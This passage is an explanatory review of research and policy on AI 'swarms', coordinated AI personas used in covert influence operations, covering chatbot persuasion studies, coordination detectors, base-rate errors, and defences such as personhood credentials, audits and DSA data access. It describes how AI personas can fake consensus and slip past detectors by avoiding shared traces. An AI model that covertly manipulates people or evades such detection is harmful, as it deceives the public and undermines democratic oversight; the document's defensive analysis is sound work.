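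The study is strong evidence against the common belief that Russian trolls on Twitter swung many voters, but it is weaker evidence about swarms. It covers one platform, cannot rule out small effects, and did not test whether the posts changed people's sense of what others thought. A swarm might also target its messages better than the troll farm did, by looking for undecided people and talking to them. Still, the study is a reason to doubt any estimate that multiplies the number of posts by some average effect, since most posts may go to people who already agree.

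Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. The site produced more articles afterwards, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. So AI can raise output without an obvious drop in quality. These results don't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers, since researchers showed the articles to the survey participants.

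Experiments with chatbots have found larger effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Science*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their belief with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. In the largest experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. As Olejnik points out, a small open model with extra training matched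 or beat a leading commercial one in several of these tests. Operators who run models on their own hardware may therefore lose little persuasive power.

These effects can't be applied directly to a feed. Participants agree to take part, read every reply and explain their own views, so the chatbot can respond to their actual reasons. A social media user can scroll past a post after half a second and may next see a friend arguing the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect, and those people had been asked to read it. Attention matters even more. If a conversation moves people by ten points but only one in a hundred targets has one, the average shift across all targets is a tenth of a point.

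A swarm could start conversations in replies and private messages, as the MEK-linked network did. Olejnik also cites an unsigned field report in which AI comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum were more persuasive than human ones, especially when personalised. That test is closer to how a covert persona would operate in a real community. But people post on ChangeMyView to hear the other side, so their minds are easier to change there than in most places online.

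The large experiments test whether one AI can win an argument, while synthetic consensus is supposed to work through the number of people who seem to agree. Lee and Lee's three-agent chat came closer to testing that, but it did not take place in a feed. Nobody has yet placed a covert group of agents in a realistic community and measured opinions weeks later, and the deception involved would make such a study hard to justify.

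### The case for doubt

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, accepts that AI improves the production of influence campaigns. Her paper *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) leaves open whether better and more plentiful campaigns influence public opinion. The company reports support this distinction, since the most productive operations were often among the least noticed. A defender of the swarm theory can answer that, because production is cheap, an operator can fail many times and needs only a few successes. This is a fair reply for rumours, since a single successful one can spread by itself. It is weaker for synthetic consensus, which needs many accounts to win and keep people's trust.

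Inga Trauthig, who researches propaganda, raised a different objection in the *Guardian*, that propagandists have lagged behind the technology. Her description fits Kenyan operators ordering tweets in batches of fifty and the Chinese campaign in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), which OpenAI called "resource-intensive". But the lag may not last. Anthropic's September report also covers hackers who ran groups of agents for hours or days with little human input, so criminals already have the tools. Influence operators are probably behind partly because they may never know whether they changed anyone's mind, while hackers know at once whether a break-in worked.

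Earlier alarms also give reason for caution. Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the evidence did not show generative AI disrupting the 2024 elections, as many people had expected, and that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They see demand as the bottleneck, because people mostly accept false stories that fit their existing beliefs.

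These arguments weaken the case for fearing a flood of fake content. They apply less to swarms, which would imitate neighbours rather than news footage, and which nobody could have run well with the models of 2024. The point about demand still partly applies, because a reader who despises a politician may assume that a crowd of strangers praising that politician are fools or bots.

Kunst responds to the lack of sightings by saying that swarms are hard to detect and that platforms restrict the data researchers would need. Both points are true, and they are reasons to infer little from the lack of sightings, but they cannot count as evidence that swarms exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm is active, and that investigators would find an active swarm 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability should fall only to 44%. If they would find it 80% of the time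 and still find nothing, it should fall to 17%.

The claim that such swarms exist would become untestable if its defenders explained every failure to find one by saying it was well hidden. They don't have to, because operators leave traces outside the platforms, in leaked files, company records and their own chats with AI models. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, named his program "fake_news_3.py". A swarm's posts must also be visible to the public if they are to fake public agreement. The more people it has to reach, the more of its accounts investigators can examine, so it is difficult for a swarm to influence many people and stay perfectly hidden.

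### What to look for

Schroeder and colleagues have made the claim easier to test by proposing indicators at three levels. For single accounts, researchers would examine whether the persona and its role stay consistent, how its style shifts, its past interactions and how it responds to correction. Olejnik suggests that too much consistency across very different conversations may be a sign of automation. This would be a weak test on its own, because many real people repeat themselves.

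Between accounts, the signs include coordinated timing, a division of tasks, repeated interaction, simultaneous changes in how accounts frame an issue, and movement across platforms. Fairly simple checks for these signs still catch some operations. The French agency's sites, for example, published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. But party activists and fan clubs also post and change their message together, so a detector needs data on how such groups normally behave before it can flag a pattern as suspicious. Schroeder and colleagues give no thresholds, and they want local speakers to check the methods in each language.

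The system-level indicators come closest to the definition of a swarm. They are information sharing between agents, adaptation when a platform intervenes, redistribution of tasks and changes of tactics. If a platform removed twenty accounts and others took over their roles within the hour, that would suggest a working swarm, but a room of paid staff could do the same. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether people or AI agents reassigned the work, and those records are held by the operator or the company whose model the operator uses.

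## The proposed defences and the objections to them

Schroeder and colleagues do not expect anyone to prevent malicious swarms completely. In BI Norwegian Business School's announcement, Schroeder described their goal as making manipulation "so costly and vulnerable" that campaigns collapse and stop being profitable.

Even imperfect defences could help. Suppose, as an invented example, that a convincing persona costs $2 to set up. If the platform removes it after ten days instead of 200, its cost rises from 1 cent a day to 20 cents, and a thousand personas would cost $200 a day instead of $10. A government could easily afford either, but it could not quickly replace months of conversations in which the personas won people's trust. Early removal therefore does more damage to a swarm than to a botnet, whose accounts have no reputation to lose.

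"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" also recommends that defenders examine how accounts coordinate and where posts come from, rather than whether posts are true. Platforms would then not have to rule on political claims. The approach also suits the threat, since a swarm could fake agreement using only true statements. However, ordinary political groups coordinate too, so they could be mistaken for swarms.

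### Finding coordinated accounts

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard approach to detecting coordination. (The *Science* article cites the 2021 conference version.) The approach assumes that genuine users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. An investigator chooses a type of trace that accounts leave, such as images, hashtags or posting times, and connects accounts that have many traces in common. Popular traces can count for less, because thousands of strangers may post the same meme. The investigator then keeps only the strongest connections and examines the remaining clusters. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues compared the images posted by 2,945 accounts, kept the strongest 1% of connections and found three suspicious clusters with 315 accounts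 in total. One supported the protests and two opposed them.

The method can show that accounts act together, but not why. In data from around the 2018 US midterms, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Some people would call that manipulation and others a protest, and a similarity score can't determine which it is. Checking for bots can't either, since most of the coordinated accounts looked human in two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check.

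AI personas weaken this approach because they can pursue one aim without leaving the same traces. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this matters by planting AI-written campaigns of five to 20 channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels, in data covering the conflict between Israel, Gaza and Iran. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts each caught campaigns with the trait they looked for, but did no better than chance against campaigns without it. A detector that compares the meaning of posts found every campaign that pushed its message often, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian.

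The detector did worse on quieter campaigns, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels in the hardest case, it also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. These errors included 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 16% of pro-Russian ones, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The errors probably occurred because outlets that relay the same agencies, or one another, look like a campaign. The planted campaigns followed a fixed plan, so a swarm that adapts might be harder to catch.

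Grimme (2026) reports a more hopeful result in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*. He planted AI-written messages in real social media data, ran a detector for AI text on each message, and pooled the results by user, time and topic. This recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the same approach found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. But the approach depends on recognising AI text, and many honest people now write with AI.

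Even a very accurate detector would flag many innocent people, because most accounts are genuine. Suppose swarms control 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 swarm accounts and 9,900 genuine ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm accounts | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Genuine accounts | 990,000 | 9,900 |

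Just over half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. If swarms controlled only 0.1% of accounts, that share would rise to 91%. In the original example, a detector with the error rates from Antonakaki and Ioannidis's hardest case would flag 8,000 swarm accounts and about 164,000 genuine ones.

A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same 95% and 1% rates, running it on the flagged accounts would leave 9,025 swarm accounts and only 99 genuine ones. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a grassroots campaign that looks coordinated in its timing will often look coordinated in its wording too. Flags are therefore better grounds for investigating accounts than for banning them.

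People influenced by a swarm are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. In a simulated version of Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the detector wrongly flagged some ordinary channels that had picked up a campaign's message. A successful swarm could therefore make its victims look like accomplices. To prevent misuse, Schroeder and colleagues call in the preprint for explicit democratic mandates, independent audits and public dashboards. Antonakaki and Ioannidis would also have audits report errors separately for each political community, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one of them.

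### Shields, simulated attacks and defensive agents

The "AI shield" is an optional program in a user's browser or operating system. As the preprint describes it, the shield would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain the label and let the user hide them. It would score posts on the user's own device, which deals with the main privacy objection. But it would be prone to the same errors as the platform's detectors, because it would use the same risk signals. If many users hid a real person's posts, that person might never find out and would have nobody to appeal to.

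"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" presents simulated attacks as one of the most promising defences. Defenders would release AI agents into an artificial copy of a platform and use what they observe to adjust the real detectors. The preprint called for such tests before every election. One objection is that the copy may be inaccurate, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis found this problem in their own simulation. Its AI-run channels were so alike that, with no campaign running, they looked about 40 times as coordinated as real channels. The detector that had found every loud campaign in real data did little better than guessing in the simulation.

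A platform that adjusted its detectors in such a simulation might make them worse. Planting test campaigns in recorded data from real users avoids this, but recorded users can't reply or change their minds, so the method tests detection and not influence. Attackers might also use the same simulators to rehearse.

Defensive agents would post accurate information and warnings where a detector had found manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that these agents could themselves drown out human voices, so they propose that the agents intervene rarely, label their posts as AI and work under human supervision. These limits are sensible, but they don't settle the harder problem of who decides what counts as accurate or "pro-democratic". That decision requires the judgements about truth that the focus on coordination was meant to avoid. A government could easily describe its own election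 propaganda as a defence against swarms.

The preprint also recommends teaching people about AI tactics before they encounter them, but acknowledges that this could deepen the general distrust that some attackers want.

### Proof of personhood

Platforms could also ask users to prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for users to do this without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. The holder can then prove cryptographically to a website that they have a valid credential, without showing which one. If the website allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 1,000 verified personas must obtain 1,000 credentials, which raises the operator's costs, as Schroeder and colleagues want.

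People can sell or lend their personhood credentials, or let an AI post for them. The credentials would also not stop cyborg propaganda, in which every account belongs to a real volunteer. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that attackers can hijack verified accounts, and that biometric checks threaten privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study, describes a system that uses iris scans to establish that each user is unique. If those scans leaked, users could not change their irises as they could a password.

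Identity verification is most dangerous for dissidents. In their October paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that opponents of the Egyptian regime used accounts without personal information to reduce the risk of repression. They therefore want verification to allow pseudonyms, with periodic re-checks and strong legal protection against unmasking. These safeguards are weaker where the government issues the credentials, because it could deny credentials to its critics even if it never learned what anyone posted. Having several independent issuers would reduce that risk, as long as platforms accepted credentials from all of them.

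European regulators have taken a similar view of age checks. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board advised platforms to avoid age checks that let them identify users unambiguously. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines do not require proof of personhood, but their reasoning supports credentials that reveal only one fact. Badges can also mislead users by implying more verification than the platform has done. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because anyone could pay for a blue check that appeared to verify an account.

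### Who would collect the evidence?

The AI Influence Observatory changed more than any other proposal between the preprint and the *Science* paper. In the preprint, it was a UN-backed body that would collect anonymised signals from platforms and AI companies, combine them with reports from civil society, issue rapid warnings and keep a public database of verified incidents. Its board would have included delegates from UN member states, technologists and watchdog groups. In *Science*, it became a distributed network. BI Norwegian Business School describes this as a network of researchers and non-governmental organisations that standardise evidence and enable a rapid response.

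This removes a serious weakness, since some member states run influence operations and could have used their seats to delay or discredit findings. But the network could not force a platform to hand over data, and its members might disagree in public during an election. It would also need money from funders who don't care which party it embarrasses.

By late 2026 the observatory was still an idea. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, called it a "flagship proposal" in the webinar *From botnets to AI swarms*. Public monitoring in the United States has shrunk. Introducing the interview in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Jackson says the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to track influence operations. Platforms still act on their own, as in a case the interview covers, X's removal of a network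 of 200,000 accounts. But when a platform alone decides what to remove and what to publish, outsiders cannot tell how much it missed.

The *Science* version also softens the preprint's demand that companies disclose within 24 hours whether an entity dealing with users is human or automated. It calls for prompt disclosure but sets no deadline. A company can disclose only what it knows, and the base-rate example shows why forcing a quick answer could lead it to wrongly label thousands of real people as automated. But a requirement to be "prompt" is hard to enforce, especially against a company that doesn't want to look for automated accounts.

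Independent researchers could look instead if they had the data, but their access has worsened in recent years. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). The EU has gone furthest in reversing this. Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying systemic risks, including risks to elections. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

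The rule has a large gap because the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this lets platforms offer only predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised figures. These would be nearly useless for finding swarms, because the detectors compare individual accounts and totals hide the links between them. Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS regards Article 40 as helpful but imperfect; Bruns (2026) summarises her keynote in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce access. Its decision against X also covered the company's failure to give researchers public data.

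The DSA also requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and submit to outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the documents so long and legalistic that their outlet built an AI tool to search them. The audits resemble the independent checks that Schroeder and colleagues call for, though the EU adopted the law in 2022, before their article was published. An audit of a platform's general safeguards also does not have to test whether its detectors can find a swarm.

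### Money and models

Some proposals do not require identifying swarms. Platforms could stop paying advertising revenue to manipulative accounts, and governments could regulate the firms that sell fake followers or whole influence campaigns. The preprint called regulation of this market a key priority because prices are low. Such rules could apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent produces the fake engagement. They also pose less danger to dissidents than identity checks, since few dissidents need to buy followers.

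The weakness is that states can fund operations without advertising revenue, and sellers can move to countries with looser rules. Platforms may hesitate because fake accounts can make their audiences look larger and more active to advertisers. Some of the politicians who would have to outlaw the trade are its customers. These conflicts of interest are reasons to have outside auditors check the results, but it is unclear who would make a reluctant government appoint them.

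The preprint's firmest demand on AI companies was that their most advanced models "must undergo" standard tests of persuasion risk, with scores published before release. In the *Science* version, this became a recommendation near the end. The softer wording fits the state of the research. A test of one chatbot may miss the danger of a large swarm, which might succeed even if each agent is only a mediocre persuader. A score at release is also a poor guide to how persuasive an operator could make the model with extra training, and a public ranking might help operators choose a model.

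OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to handle it through usage rules and monitoring instead. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. None of these measures is the common test with published scores that the preprint proposed.

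Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit all measures of this kind. Their developers can test them before release but cannot recall them afterwards, and an operator can retrain them or turn off a watermark. The operator also escapes the AI companies' monitoring, but defences on social media platforms still apply.

### Weak institutions and under-served languages

Most of these proposals assume fairly independent courts, regulators and media. In their October paper, Schroeder and colleagues consider countries where the government may be the manipulator. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. In Ethiopia, researchers have described a government-organised "media army" and officials who used the language of fact-checking in their own messages. Such a government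 could use a swarm detector to discredit a real protest movement, or cite a warning about swarms as an excuse to shut down the internet.

The paper therefore calls for safeguards on the defences as well as on AI. Monitoring should be transparent and accountable, protect political speech and involve groups outside government. The paper also suggests that the African Union and the regional blocs ECOWAS and IGAD, which already coordinate election observation, should jointly monitor AI-enabled influence. Joint monitoring would suit campaigns that cross borders, but governments run these organisations, so the plan brings back the conflict of interest that the *Science* paper avoided when it dropped the UN-backed board.

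In many African languages, a shortage of data makes it harder to run a convincing automated swarm but also weakens moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordination, which the paper calls a "double asymmetry". Attackers can hire local speakers to make up for a poor model, but a platform that has never tested its detector in a language may not know that the detector fails there. The problem extends beyond Africa. Antonakaki and Ioannidis covered only English and Russian, although much of the Telegram discussion of the conflict they studied is in Arabic, Hebrew and Persian.

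Online defences also miss many of the people a false story reaches. The October paper cites estimates that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed. Low internet use limits a swarm's direct reach, but the people who are online include journalists, politicians and teachers, who pass on what they read. If a rumour spreads from social media to a radio talk show, listeners won't see the label on the original post. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend supporting community radio, local fact-checkers and the translation of verification materials. These measures would also be useful against human propagandists.
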